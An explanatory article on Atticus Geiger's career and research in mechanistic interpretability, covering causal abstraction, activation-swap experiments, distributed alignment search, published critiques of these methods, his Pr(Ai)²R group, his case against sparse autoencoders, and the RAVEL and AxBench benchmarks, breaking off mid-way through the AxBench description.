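# Atticus Geiger: career and main works, from Stanford linguistics to the Pr(Ai)²R Group and Goodfire

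## Who is Atticus Geiger, and how did he come from linguistics to interpretability?

Atticus Geiger is a researcher in mechanistic interpretability, which explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. He is best known for his work on causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. In *Causal Abstraction* (2025), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues present it as a theoretical foundation for the field. He earned a PhD in linguistics at Stanford, started a small research group called Pr(Ai)²R in 2023, and now works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI systems to understand and design them. He lists Goodfire as his affiliation in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), by Todd, Haklay and colleagues.

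A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of numerical steps. Researchers call the list of numbers computed at one of these steps an activation. Anyone with a copy of the network can read and overwrite every activation, but the numbers are hard to interpret because there are so many and none are labeled. In a short talk, *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, Geiger (2023) compared this problem to understanding a hurricane or a brain, because the researcher has to reduce many tiny variables to a few large ones without misdescribing the system.

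People use the term "mechanistic interpretability" loosely. In the course slides *The Emerging Causal Paradigm in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Geiger lists four senses, which he credits to Saphra and Wiegreffe. The broadest cultural sense includes any AI researcher interested in model internals. Geiger's work fits the narrow technical sense, which covers only research that explains networks through their causal mechanisms.

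### Stanford and his advisers

Geiger's CV lists three Stanford degrees: a B.S. in Symbolic Systems (2015 to 2019), an M.S. in Computer Science (2016 to 2019) and a PhD in Linguistics (September 2019 to December 2023). Symbolic Systems combines computer science with linguistics, philosophy and psychology. In the summer of 2016, he worked on cloud software for satellite data at the Alaska Satellite Facility. His language research began the next summer, when he was an intern with the linguist Lauri Karttunen and Ignacio Cases, then a doctoral student, building a dataset about implicatives. These are verbs that imply whether something happened. For example, "Ann managed to lock the door" implies that she locked it, while "Ann forgot to lock the door" implies that she didn't.

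Christopher Potts and Thomas Icard supervised both Geiger's undergraduate thesis and his doctorate. Potts is a linguist who studies meaning with computational tools. He had helped create SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs used to train and test networks on inference, and much of Geiger's early work starts from that kind of data. Icard is a philosopher who works on causality, language, reasoning and decision making, according to his Stanford Law School speaker profile. He introduced natural logic, which draws inferences directly from the words of a sentence without first translating them into formulas. He also contributed the idea, from a 2017 paper of his, that an algorithm can be treated as a causal model. A causal model is a set of variables with rules that determine each variable's value from the values of others.

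Noah Goodman and Michael Frank, who both study human cognition, were Geiger's mentors and sat on his dissertation committee. With Frank and Potts, he wrote an article for *Psychological Review* on how networks without built-in symbols reason about relations. Goodman co-authored much of his later interpretability work. In his dissertation, *Uncovering and inducing interpretable causal structure in deep learning models* (2023), Geiger argued that a good explanation of a model must be simple enough for a person to follow and still agree with the underlying causal details.

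### Testing networks by their answers, 2018 and 2019

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, the hypothesis "The three children are not holding flowers" follows from the premise "The three children are not holding plants" because flowers are plants, so the correct label is entailment. Swapping the two sentences changes the label to neutral, because children without flowers might still be holding ferns.

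By 2018 networks did well on large collections of such pairs, but several teams had found accidental patterns in the collections that made the scores hard to trust. In response, Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2018) generated sentences from a small grammar in *Stress-Testing Neural Models of Natural Language Inference with Multiply-Quantified Sentences*. Every sentence has the same shape: quantifier, adjective, noun, an optional "does not", adverb, verb, and then a second quantifier, adjective and noun. The quantifiers are "every", "not every", "some" and "no". Each noun, verb, adjective and adverb slot draws on 100 words, none of which implies or excludes another, and the adjectives and adverb can be absent. The vocabulary is therefore trivial, and all the difficulty comes from how quantifiers and negation interact. An automatic theorem prover labeled the pairs.

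The team trained five kinds of network on 500,000 pairs and tested them on 10,000 new ones. Three reached about 96 percent accuracy. Because the team had built every example, it could pick out the test pairs that are neutral only because some of the nouns, verbs or modifiers differ. On those pairs, the same three networks scored between 27 and 36 percent. They had mostly lost the information about which words filled each position in the sentence. For example, "Every Swiss baker madly rubs some rock" and "Every wild baker sells some rock" are neutral, but with the particular words blanked out, the second looks like the first minus an adverb, which would be an entailment.

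Geiger and his co-authors blamed the errors on a bottleneck. Two of the three networks compress each sentence into 100 numbers before comparing the pair, and doubling that to 200 changed almost nothing. The third could compare individual words across the sentences and still made the same errors, though its results varied a lot between runs. Only the CompTreeNN, which the team designed for the task, was nearly perfect, at 99.85 percent. It first matches the words of the premise and hypothesis, then works up through the sentence structure. This design gives the network a lot of help, and Geiger and his colleagues acknowledged that its success might be more of a challenge than a victory for deep learning.

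Geiger's honours thesis, *Can Natural Language Inference Models Perform Natural Logic Reasoning?*, came out of the same project and won a Firestone Medal in June 2019. Stanford gives the Firestone and its counterpart for the humanities and arts to the top 10 percent of each year's honours theses, according to Stanford News' *Stanford undergrads awarded for honors theses*. He and Potts also held a Facebook research grant in 2019 and 2020 for work on fair tests of language understanding.

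A network can fail a test because it cannot learn the rule, or because its training data did not determine the rule, in which case no network could have passed. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to tell these apart in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*. They describe a task as a tree in which each node has a function that combines the values from the nodes below it. They imagine a very simple learner that knows the shape of the tree and memorises which inputs produced which output at each node. A training set is fair if this learner gets the whole task right after seeing it. It will do so if the training examples give the function at each node every input it can receive.

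Their small example comes from logic. Consider sentences of the form "if A then B", where A is true or false, and B is "true", "false", "not true" or "not false". There are eight of these, and four are enough for training:

- if true then false
- if true then not false
- if false then true
- if false then not true

These four cover every combination of truth values for "if … then", and both truth values with and without "not". The learner has never seen "if true then not true", but it has seen that "not true" is false and that "if true then false" is false, so it can work out the answer. The team argued that some earlier tests were unfair by this standard because they held back entire patterns of reasoning that the training data did not determine.

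The team then built the hardest fair version of its 2018 task, using only the training data needed to make it fair. The memorising learner is given the correct value at every node, so the team also gave the networks correct labels for the matching phrases inside each pair of sentences. Without those labels, every network failed, as expected from the definition. The table gives average test accuracy over five runs, in percent.

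| Network | 2018, all test pairs | 2018, pairs neutral only because words differ | 2019, hardest fair test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | 69.66 | 82.30 | 53.99 |
| LSTM (reads word by word) | 95.61 | 26.90 | 52.51 |
| Tree network, one sentence at a time | 95.99 | 31.09 | 53.73 |
| LSTM with attention across sentences | 95.82 | 35.69 | 47.28 |
| CompTreeNN (aligned tree) | 99.85 | 98.05 | 80.21 |
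| CompTreeNTN (aligned tree, richer combining step) | – | – | 90.32 |

The plain LSTM got 98 percent on its training data but 53 percent on the fair test, so it had mostly memorised rather than generalised. Geiger and colleagues concluded that it failed because standard architectures did not let the two sentences interact enough while the network worked out their meaning.

That conclusion soon looked outdated. Two years later Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained BERT, a general-purpose language model that Google had released in 2018, on that same hardest task and got 88.5 percent. BERT had no aligned tree built in, but unlike the 2019 networks it had already been trained on a large amount of English text, so the result doesn't separate the effect of architecture from the effect of pretraining. All of these networks are tiny by present standards,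 and the scores are interesting now mainly because they led Geiger to ask whether BERT had formed something like a tree inside.

### Swapping activations, 2020

The turning point came in the first year of his doctorate, when he studied a simpler kind of reasoning. Dancing entails moving, but *not* moving entails *not* dancing, because the word "not" reverses the direction of an entailment. With Potts and Kyle Richardson, who worked at the Allen Institute for AI, Geiger built a dataset around this fact called MoNLI, presented in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020). They made its 2,678 sentence pairs by hand from SNLI sentences, replacing one noun with a broader or narrower one, as in the pair about the children with their plants and flowers. In 1,202 of the pairs, the noun is in the scope of a "not".

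A BERT model with ordinary NLI training scored 94.4 percent on the pairs without "not" and 2.2 percent on the pairs with it. MoNLI has only two labels, so random guessing would score about 50 percent. A score of 2.2 means the model treated negated sentences almost exactly as if the "not" were missing. SNLI was part of the cause, since only 38 of its examples have negation in both sentences, but adding a second collection with about 18,000 such examples hardly helped.

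So the team trained the models further on some of the negated pairs and held back certain nouns for the test. The training examples used "not" with people, instruments and food, for instance, while the test examples used it with dogs, buildings and balls. BERT reached 90 percent on the new test and kept its score on SNLI. Three simpler networks did slightly better on the new test but lost between 7 and 31 points on SNLI.

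BERT's answers could not show whether it now reasoned in the right way. Geiger and colleagues pointed out that no formal result connects passing a generalisation test with having any particular internal structure, and two networks can give the same answers by different routes. They also had reason for caution because a BERT with no pretraining scored 62 percent, which suggests that a model could get some of the answers right by using quirks of the dataset.

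They therefore wrote down the algorithm they hoped to find. It works out the relation between the two nouns, reverses that relation if the sentence contains "not", and returns the result. They then applied Icard's idea and read the algorithm as a causal model with one intermediate variable, the relation between the nouns. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and lets the rest of the computation run. The model predicts that setting the noun relation to its opposite, and changing nothing else, will flip the answer.

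The usual tool at the time was a probe, a small classifier that predicts a piece of information from a network's activations. The team looked at 36 places in BERT, and probes could predict the noun relation at 34 of them. But a probe only detects a correlation, so the information might be in an activation that the network never uses.

To test whether the network used the information in its activations, the team swapped activations between inputs. They called this an interchange intervention, though many researchers call it activation patching. In his 2023 talk, Geiger stressed that the inserted value is one the network actually computes for some input. This distinguishes the method from steering, in which a researcher alters an activation to change what the model does.

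One swap starts with a negated pair that has "trees" in the premise and "elms" in the hypothesis. Trees are the broader category, so the relation between the nouns runs backwards, from hypothesis to premise. The "not" reverses it, and BERT correctly outputs entailment. BERT is then run on a pair that goes from "pugs" to "dogs", where the relation runs forwards, and the activation that supposedly stores this relation is saved. Finally, BERT is run on the tree sentences again with the saved activation pasted in. If the activation holds the noun relation and BERT relies on it, the output should change to neutral, because the "not" still in the sentence now reverses a forward relation. If the output stays at entailment, the information that matters must be somewhere else. As a control, pasting in an activation from a pair with the *same* noun relation as the tree sentences should change nothing.

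The general condition fits on one line. Write A for the algorithm, r for its noun relation, N for the network and L for a location in it. For every two inputs i and j in a set S, the team required

A(i, with r set to its value on j) = N(i, with L set to its value on j).

Checking this everywhere would have taken nearly 300 million swaps. The team instead sampled swaps at all 36 places and chose the most promising one, the third of BERT's twelve layers at the changed noun in the hypothesis. They then ran every possible swap there, about 7 million. The condition did not hold across the whole dataset, but a search found four separate groups of examples, with 98, 63, 47 and 37 members, within which every swap gave the predicted answer. Together the groups contain 245 of the 2,678 examples, or about 9 percent.

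If swaps merely scrambled the output, the expected number of groups with more than 20 members would be below one in a hundred million, so noise is not a serious explanation. A network that ignored the swaps altogether is harder to rule out, because it would pass every control, so the search kept only groups in which some swaps changed the answer. The largest group involves just 13 of the dataset's 69 narrower nouns. The team took this as a sign that it had found a coherent region of meaning, but it also means that the best evidence comes from a small part of the vocabulary.

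The title's wording, "partially embed", seems about right. The team noted that larger groups might exist, since its search used a shortcut and it had fully tested only one location. It also suspected that swapping a whole activation was too crude. Geiger later addressed this problem with distributed alignment search, which looks for the relevant directions within an activation.

The 2020 paper also lacked a theory of exactly when a set of successful swaps justifies the claim that a network implements an algorithm, and Geiger and colleagues described the method as "not yet formally grounded". Geiger was already looking for that grounding in the spring of 2020, when he gave a guest lecture on causal abstraction and its use for analysing neural networks to a graduate logic seminar in Stanford's philosophy department.

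## What did he build with Potts, Icard, Wu and Goodman, and does it hold up?

After 2020, Geiger and his collaborators at Stanford turned the activation swap into a general method. They worked out what a set of successful swaps proves and learned to search for an algorithm's variables inside models with billions of parameters. Critics have since shown that a network can pass the swap test without using the algorithm, and Geiger has accepted part of that criticism.

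### Adding three numbers

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger and colleagues explained the idea with a network that adds three single-digit numbers. A person might add the first two and then add the third. For the inputs 1, 2, 3, the first sum is 3 and the answer is 6. For 4, 5, 6, the first sum is 9. If that 9 replaces the first sum in the 1, 2, 3 calculation and nothing else changes, the answer becomes 9 + 3 = 12.

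Suppose the network stores the first sum at some location. If a researcher saves the activation there when the input is 4, 5, 6 and pastes it into the run on 1, 2, 3, the network should also answer 12. If it still answers 6, the location doesn't hold the first sum, or nothing later in the network uses it. An answer of 15 would suggest that the pasted activation carried the third number too.

If the swap works for every pair of inputs, and a similar test works for the location of the third number, then the adding procedure is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that the simple causal model matches the complex one under corresponding interventions. The network can be much messier than the procedure. For example, the activation that holds the first sum may correlate with the third number, as long as later steps don't use that information.

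The 2021 paper supplied the theory that the 2020 paper lacked. It took the definition of constructive abstraction from Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern's work on causal models and showed that matching swaps satisfy it. Under this definition, each variable in the simple model has its own non-overlapping group of neurons (a neuron is one number in an activation). The paper also set out the steps of the 2020 study as a general procedure.

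Geiger and his co-authors used this to look for a tree inside the BERT model that had done well on the hard quantifier task. They took 1,000 examples that the model got right and ran swaps on all one million ordered pairs. For almost every node of the tree, they found a sizeable group of examples within which every swap gave the predicted answer. The groups were much smaller in an LSTM, which had failed the task. Probes detected the relation between the object phrases at nearly every location they checked, while swaps worked at only a few. They tested each node separately, though, so the result doesn't show that BERT computes the whole tree at once.

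Later papers mostly report a simpler measure, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). It is the share of tested swaps after which the network gives the output the simple model predicts.

### Distributed alignment search

Swapping whole neurons only works if each variable has neurons to itself, but networks often spread one variable over many neurons and use the same neuron for several variables. Networks also have far too many groups of neurons to try one by one. Geiger, Wu and colleagues addressed both problems with distributed alignment search (DAS) in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023).

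Their small example is a network that computes "p and q", with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" if the neurons add up to more than 1.8. When p is false and q is true, a researcher can replace the first neuron's value with its value from a run where both are true. If that neuron held p, the answer would become "true", but the neuron only rises from −0.34 to 0.60 while the other stays at 0.94, so the total is 1.54 and the answer stays "false". If the researcher first rotates the two values back by 20 degrees, the first coordinate is exactly p. Swapping that coordinate and rotating forward again gives a total of 1.88, and the network answers "true".

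In a real network nobody knows the right rotation, so DAS learns it:

1. Freeze the network, choose an activation to study, and choose how many coordinates, k, the variable will get.
2. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and record the activation on each.
3. Rotate both activations, replace k coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotate the result back.
4. Let the network finish its run, and compare its output with what the simple model predicts for the same swap.
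5. Adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the error, and repeat with new pairs of inputs.

The new activation is

R⊤[(I − P) R h_base + P R h_source].

h_base and h_source are the two recorded activations. The matrix R rotates an activation into new coordinates, and its transpose R⊤ undoes the rotation. Only R changes during training. The projection P keeps the k chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero. I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, so I − P keeps the coordinates that P sets to zero. If R is also the identity, the formula reduces to the older swap of whole neurons.

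The main experiment used a puzzle from developmental psychology. The network is given two pairs of objects and must output "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. So A, A, B, B is true, as is A, B, C, D, but A, B, C, C is false. The natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS reached an IIA of 100 percent for this algorithm, compared with 60 percent for a brute-force search over groups of neurons. An algorithm that stores only the identity of the first object scored about 50 percent, which is chance. These scores are the best of three runs, measured on the data used to train the rotation.

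Geiger and colleagues also returned to the 2020 dataset of negated sentences. DAS found a perfect match in BERT for an algorithm with one variable for negation and another for the relation between the two nouns. But the coordinates that seemed to hold the relation split almost perfectly into one part for each noun. BERT was apparently storing the two words there but not yet the relation between them. So even a perfect score can leave it unclear what a variable contains.

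### The Alpaca study

DAS still required someone to guess k, the number of coordinates. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns that number. The team applied it to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA that follows instructions. The task was to determine whether a price fell between two given amounts, and Alpaca was correct 85 percent of the time. The team compared four algorithms that would all solve the task perfectly.

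| What the algorithm stores | Best IIA, percent |
|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 90 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 86 |
| The midpoint of the range | 70 |
| The range itself | 72 |

Random rotations scored about 50 percent for the top two algorithms and 60 percent for the others, so the gap is larger than it first looks. IIA can exceed the model's accuracy because a swap sometimes puts the model in a better state than its own computation did.

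The most convincing evidence is that the learned rotation kept working when the task changed. The team trained it on one price range and got 95 percent on another. It scored 83 percent both when they put irrelevant text before the instruction and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". They also ran the method on a LLaMA with random parameters, which can't do the task. The method reached up to 69 percent there, about the score from always giving the most common answer, but fell to zero on all of these checks.

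Zhengxuan Wu, then at Stanford, was an equal first author with Geiger on the DAS paper and the Alpaca study, and is listed first on the latter. Wu is also the first author of pyvene, the open-source library through which the team released its code.

### A theory for other methods

*Causal Abstraction*, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025, is the fullest version of the theory. Earlier versions covered interventions that replace a variable's rule, for instance with a fixed value. Geiger and colleagues extended the theory to any operation that builds a new rule from the old one. In a DAS swap, for example, the old rule still determines the coordinates that the swap doesn't change. They also precisely defined neurons that serve several purposes and explanations that are only partly faithful.

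The central condition is that two procedures must give the same result. In the first, a researcher intervenes on the network and then translates its state into the simple model's terms. In the second, the researcher translates the intervention first and carries it out on the simple model.

The paper uses this language to describe many methods that researchers had developed separately. Some, such as activation patching, path patching, causal tracing and steering, change activations to see what happens. Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through a component, causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis by swapping activations that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, and circuit analysis looks for the part of a network that performs a task. Concept erasure removes information about a concept, and differential binary masking learns which neurons to intervene on. Sparse autoencoders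 are second networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. The common language makes claims based on these methods easier to compare, but it doesn't show that any particular claim is true.

### Do the swaps create illusions?

Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda argued in 2023 that DAS can find a direction that gives the expected output when swapped but plays no part in the network's normal computation. Such a direction combines a component that varies with the input but has no effect on later steps with one that normally stays constant but would affect them if it changed. Swapping along the combined direction uses the variation in the first component to change the second, which then alters the output.

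Their toy network has three hidden neurons and copies its input. The first and third neurons equal the input, and the second is always 0. The output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so the first has no effect. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping along the direction halfway between the first two neurons moves the second neuron from 0 to 2 and leaves the third at 1, so the output is 5. The swap appears to work perfectly because the output matches the source input, but it changes the output through a neuron that is never active in normal use.

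In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected to the test for spotting these cases. The test removes the part of a direction that later steps ignore and checks whether the effect survives. They applied it to the third neuron alone, which Makelov and his co-authors think really carries the signal. The full swap gives 5, but the trimmed one gives 1.8, so the test would reject this neuron too.

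Wu and colleagues also questioned the evidence from real models. In one experiment, GPT-2 is given a sentence saying that Mary and John went to the store and that John gave milk to someone, and must complete it with "Mary". GPT-2 got 91.6 percent of the sentences right, but Makelov and his co-authors' swaps in one type of layer had an interchange intervention accuracy of at most 4.2 percent. Wu and colleagues interpreted this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov's team had used a different measure, based on how far the swap shifted the model's preference between the two names.

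The reply is a strong argument against the test but a weaker answer to the underlying worry, because the swap in the toy network does use a route that the network otherwise doesn't. Wu and Geiger's team expected such cases to be common and regarded them as facts about how networks represent things. That view is reasonable if the aim is to learn how a network can be controlled, but less so if it is to learn how the network normally gets its answers.

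### Any network, any algorithm

DAS uses rotations, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires that. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map between network and algorithm can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves it, under four further conditions:

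- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite strings of text can.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.

Roughly, if an activation still identifies the input, a sufficiently complicated map can compute the algorithm's answer and pick an activation that produces it. The map then performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

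Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that can't do the task. On the same/different puzzle, a flexible nonlinear map reached over 80 percent IIA in a network with random parameters. On the Mary and John task, such maps reached 100 percent in randomly initialised language models. Linear maps did well on that task only once the model had finished training, which is some evidence that linear maps pick up something the model has learned.

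Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem. They connect it to the older argument of the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under a loose enough definition of computation, almost any physical object runs any program. They keep the permissive definition of implementing an algorithm, because even a contorted map gives a researcher perfect control over the network in the algorithm's terms, but they deny that every true claim of this kind is a good *explanation*.

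Geiger and colleagues think a good explanation should also predict what a system will do in new situations. If a child solves the same/different puzzle with shapes and faces, really uses the natural algorithm, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also solve the puzzle with arrows. A map that doesn't reflect how the system works gives no reason to expect this. Partly for this reason, they think linear maps may be a good choice, but they expect some representations to need more complex maps.

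They also say that Sutter's team found the required maps strikingly hard to learn. That is true of one algorithm, but the team had little trouble with the others. The difficult one stores the first object, and its accuracy stayed near 50 percent even with nonlinear maps. The reply's appeal to new situations is stronger, and the two sides are close on this point, since the theorem doesn't guarantee that a map will work on new inputs. But the reply gives up the idea that a high IIA is enough by itself and offers no general rule for which maps to allow.

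### What to do with a partial match

Most scores are well below 100 percent, and an average doesn't show whether an explanation is slightly wrong everywhere or right for some inputs and wrong for others. In *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), Li, Tan and colleagues (with Icard and Geiger as senior authors) sort the inputs to distinguish these cases. They link two inputs if swaps between them work in both directions, and then look for large groups in which at least 98 percent of the pairs are linked. This is a looser requirement than in the 2020 paper, which looked for perfect groups. They then train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

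In one test, they trained a small GPT-2 to compute "(A and B) or C". DAS found a location that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 78 percent. The inputs it explained well were mostly those where "A and B" was false, which makes the final answer equal to C. So the location held C, and the 78 percent came from cases where C and the final answer agree. The team recovered the whole formula by repeating the procedure.

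They also studied how Gemma 2, a small Google model, finds an item in a list of ten groups such as "John fills a cup with beer". They hypothesized that the model tracks the group's position. Only 24 percent of input pairs were linked overall, but the hypothesis worked well for the first three groups and the last one. A classifier that used the model's internal features picked out new inputs on which the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 98 percent. Testing on new inputs matters because inputs chosen for their successful swaps are bound to score well.

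Li and colleagues note that their method needs a starting hypothesis, and that they tested it mostly on explanations with a single variable. The method is most useful for finding what is wrong with an explanation.

### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that restricting the maps to linear ones doesn't remove the problem. It begins with an invented grammar rule in which masculine subjects take a singular verb and feminine subjects take a plural one, as in "The man next to the counter is" and "The woman next to the counter are".

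Adding a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections doesn't change how an ordinary language model behaves. But a map can choose a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Swapping values along that direction between two sentences whose subjects differ in gender then changes the verb, as if the model chose singular or plural by gender. The researchers call this a parasite feature. They proved that linear maps can produce one whenever some direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another steers the output. A similar theorem, with stricter conditions, covers rotations.

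Real models don't need the extra neuron. In Pythia-1b, a small open model, the team found that a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of just two coordinates gave a map that made the subject's gender strongly affect the verb. Plain rotations, which standard DAS uses, had some effect but not a consistently strong one.

Nobody would seriously propose the gender rule, and the model's ordinary answers are enough to reject it. Their other main case is more worrying because the hypothesis is plausible. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1 percent accuracy, and it might well store whether to carry a one. 27 + 64 needs a carry and 18 + 11 doesn't, so swapping the carry from the second sum into the first should change 91 to 81. The team found a map that produced such changes. But when they deleted the two dimensions it used, the model still got 98.8 percent of sums right, so it hardly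 seems to need them. They caution that models can sometimes compensate for deleted parts.

The 2024 reply to Makelov doesn't settle this. It defends directions that include a component later steps ignore, whereas the model can use both halves of a parasite feature, though not together. Sutter and colleagues treat Makelov's illusions as a special case. Testing on new inputs might not help either, because a model's directions for gender and verb number probably work in many sentences. None of Geiger's papers described here responds to the objection.

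## What was the Pr(Ai)²R Group, and what did he argue for while leading it?

The Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group was a remote non-profit that Geiger started in October 2023, two months before he finished his doctorate. The "Ai" in its short name, Pr(Ai)²R, is squared because the initials appear twice, in "AI" and in "Alignment and Interpretability". According to his CV, Geiger started the group with a grant from Open Philanthropy, which funds work on risks from advanced AI, and the group offered research internships to students in different countries. On his homepage, he describes its aim as developing the theory of interpretability to produce better methods for understanding and controlling AI.

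Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $737,000 over two years for interpretability research, open-source course materials on mechanistic interpretability, and a mentorship program. Good Ventures, a partner foundation, dates the award to September 2024 in its online grant entry, *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group*. Geiger's CV lists the group's Open Philanthropy funding as running from 2023 to 2025.

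It is unclear whether the group is still active. Geiger's undated homepage lists him as the group's principal investigator, but he now gives Goodfire as his affiliation. On the three studies below, only Geiger lists the group as an affiliation. His co-authors worked at universities, mainly Stanford and Northeastern, so the studies were collaborations between Geiger and academic labs rather than the work of a separate team. All three studies acknowledge funding from Open Philanthropy.

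### Predicting, controlling and understanding

Geiger gave his fullest account of how interpretability should work in an October 2024 talk, *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*. He said the field might help people predict, control and understand a model, and argued that each goal needs its own tools.

For prediction, he recommended probes, which could detect, for example, whether the input is in French. He suggested that training a probe to predict how the model will behave might be more useful for safety.

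Control includes steering. One simple way to steer a model is to collect angry texts and calm texts, average the model's activations on each set, and subtract the calm average from the angry one. The result is a direction w. Adding it to an activation h gives

h + αw,

which should make the model angrier. The number α sets the strength.

Geiger complained that researchers rarely compared steering with the obvious alternatives. To make a model angry, for example, they could ask it to be angry or fine-tune it (train it further) on angry text. He had not yet seen a setting where steering was the better choice, and he thought finding one was the most important next step. He raised the possibility that steering could replace some of the instructions in a prompt overloaded with perhaps a thousand of them.

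Geiger regards understanding as the real aim of mechanistic interpretability, and he recommended causal abstraction as a way to achieve it. He thinks the method suits neural networks much better than weather or brains, where experiments are expensive and difficult.

He also wanted researchers to decide before an experiment what would count as success. His example was the interpretability team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which he admired for testing its hypotheses strictly and then concluding that interpretability was very hard. But when someone asked whether people should use the full formalism of causal abstraction, his own theory, he answered that this was "basically never necessary".

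### The case against sparse autoencoders

Geiger aimed his sharpest criticism at sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which researchers use because single neurons are hard to interpret. An SAE works in two steps:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of numbers z, with the function σ setting every entry below a threshold to zero. The decoder then approximately rebuilds the activation from z. Training penalises both the difference between x and the rebuilt x̂ and the use of many nonzero entries, so each activation becomes a combination of a few entries, called features. The features start without names, and a language model usually labels them from the texts that activate them. It might label one "Golden Gate Bridge", for example. Each feature also has a direction in W_dec, which researchers can use for steering.

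Geiger's main objection was that SAEs learn only from the activations that ordinary inputs produce. Their training data doesn't include what happens to the output when someone changes an activation, so he saw no reason to expect the features to reveal the model's mechanism. He compared this training to "doing science without ever doing experiments".

An audience member objected that nothing in a network is hidden, and that observation can reveal causes as well as experiments can if researchers measure every relevant variable. Geiger disagreed, and pointed out that the results of interventions are easy to generate but missing from the training data. His argument is stronger, at least for standard SAEs, because they learn from activations at one location and get no information about what later layers do with them.

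He also objected that an SAE breaks up an activation the same way whatever the context, which may not be how models work. Finally, he argued that if researchers can describe what a feature should do, they can also collect labeled examples of it, and a method trained on those examples will find a better feature. He therefore expected that SAEs would never supply the features for critical systems. But he granted that an SAE might find a concept nobody had thought of, because it learns without labels.

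*Position* (2025) gives the best defence of SAEs. It argues that they may be weaker when researchers already know which concept they want, but are especially good for discovering unknown ones. An auditor could use them to find an unexpected concept that biases a model's decisions, and a medical researcher could use them to find one that predicts patients' health. Geiger's practical argument doesn't apply here, since nobody can label examples of a concept they haven't thought of. His point about experiments still matters, but mainly means that researchers should test a newly discovered feature with interventions before treating it as part of the model's mechanism.

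Geiger proposed instead to scale up distributed alignment search (DAS), which does learn from interventions. His HyperDAS project trained a second network to choose where to intervene, given a description in ordinary language. At the time of the talk, it had worked only in a toy setting.

### Separating facts about the same thing

Geiger had already helped build one of the benchmarks he called for. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can isolate one fact about an entity in a model's activations without disturbing the other facts about it. He worked on it with Jing Huang, Wu and Potts at Stanford and Mor Geva at Tel Aviv University.

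Suppose a method has proposed a feature for a city's continent. The researchers run the model on "Paris is in the continent of", but replace the value of that feature with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. The model should now answer "Asia". If they make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak", the answer should still be "French". The final score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. The dataset covers 3,552 cities, along with 563 to 986 each of Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each type has four to six attributes.

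The team ran the test on Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta. The table gives percentage scores for some of the methods on entities and prompts left out of training.

| Method | What it learns from | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the whole activation | Nothing | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| SAE | Activations, then labels to choose features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | Labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
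| DAS | Swaps that should change the answer | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | The same, plus swaps that should not | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The ranking fits Geiger's argument, but the test favours his method. DAS trains on the same kind of swap that the benchmark scores, and the multi-task version, which the team introduced in this paper, trains on both halves of the score. The SAE also had only 100,000 Wikipedia sentences to train on for each type of entity.

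Even the best score was far from 100. All five supervised methods had trouble separating a city's country from its language, and its latitude from its longitude. The methods had different training objectives, so the trouble probably arose because the model itself doesn't represent these facts fully separately.

### Steering against simple baselines

Three months after the talk, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering, prompting and fine-tuning, as Geiger had asked. Geiger was the only author not at Stanford.

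The team took 500 concepts from the automatic labels of Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. For each concept, it had 72 training texts that expressed the concept, written by GPT-4o mini, and 72 ordinary answers from the Gemma model under test. In the steering test, the model had to follow an unrelated instruction while working the concept into its answer. A language model then rated the answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction, and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

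3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency).

If any rating is zero, the overall score is zero, so an answer that keeps mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the instruction scores zero.

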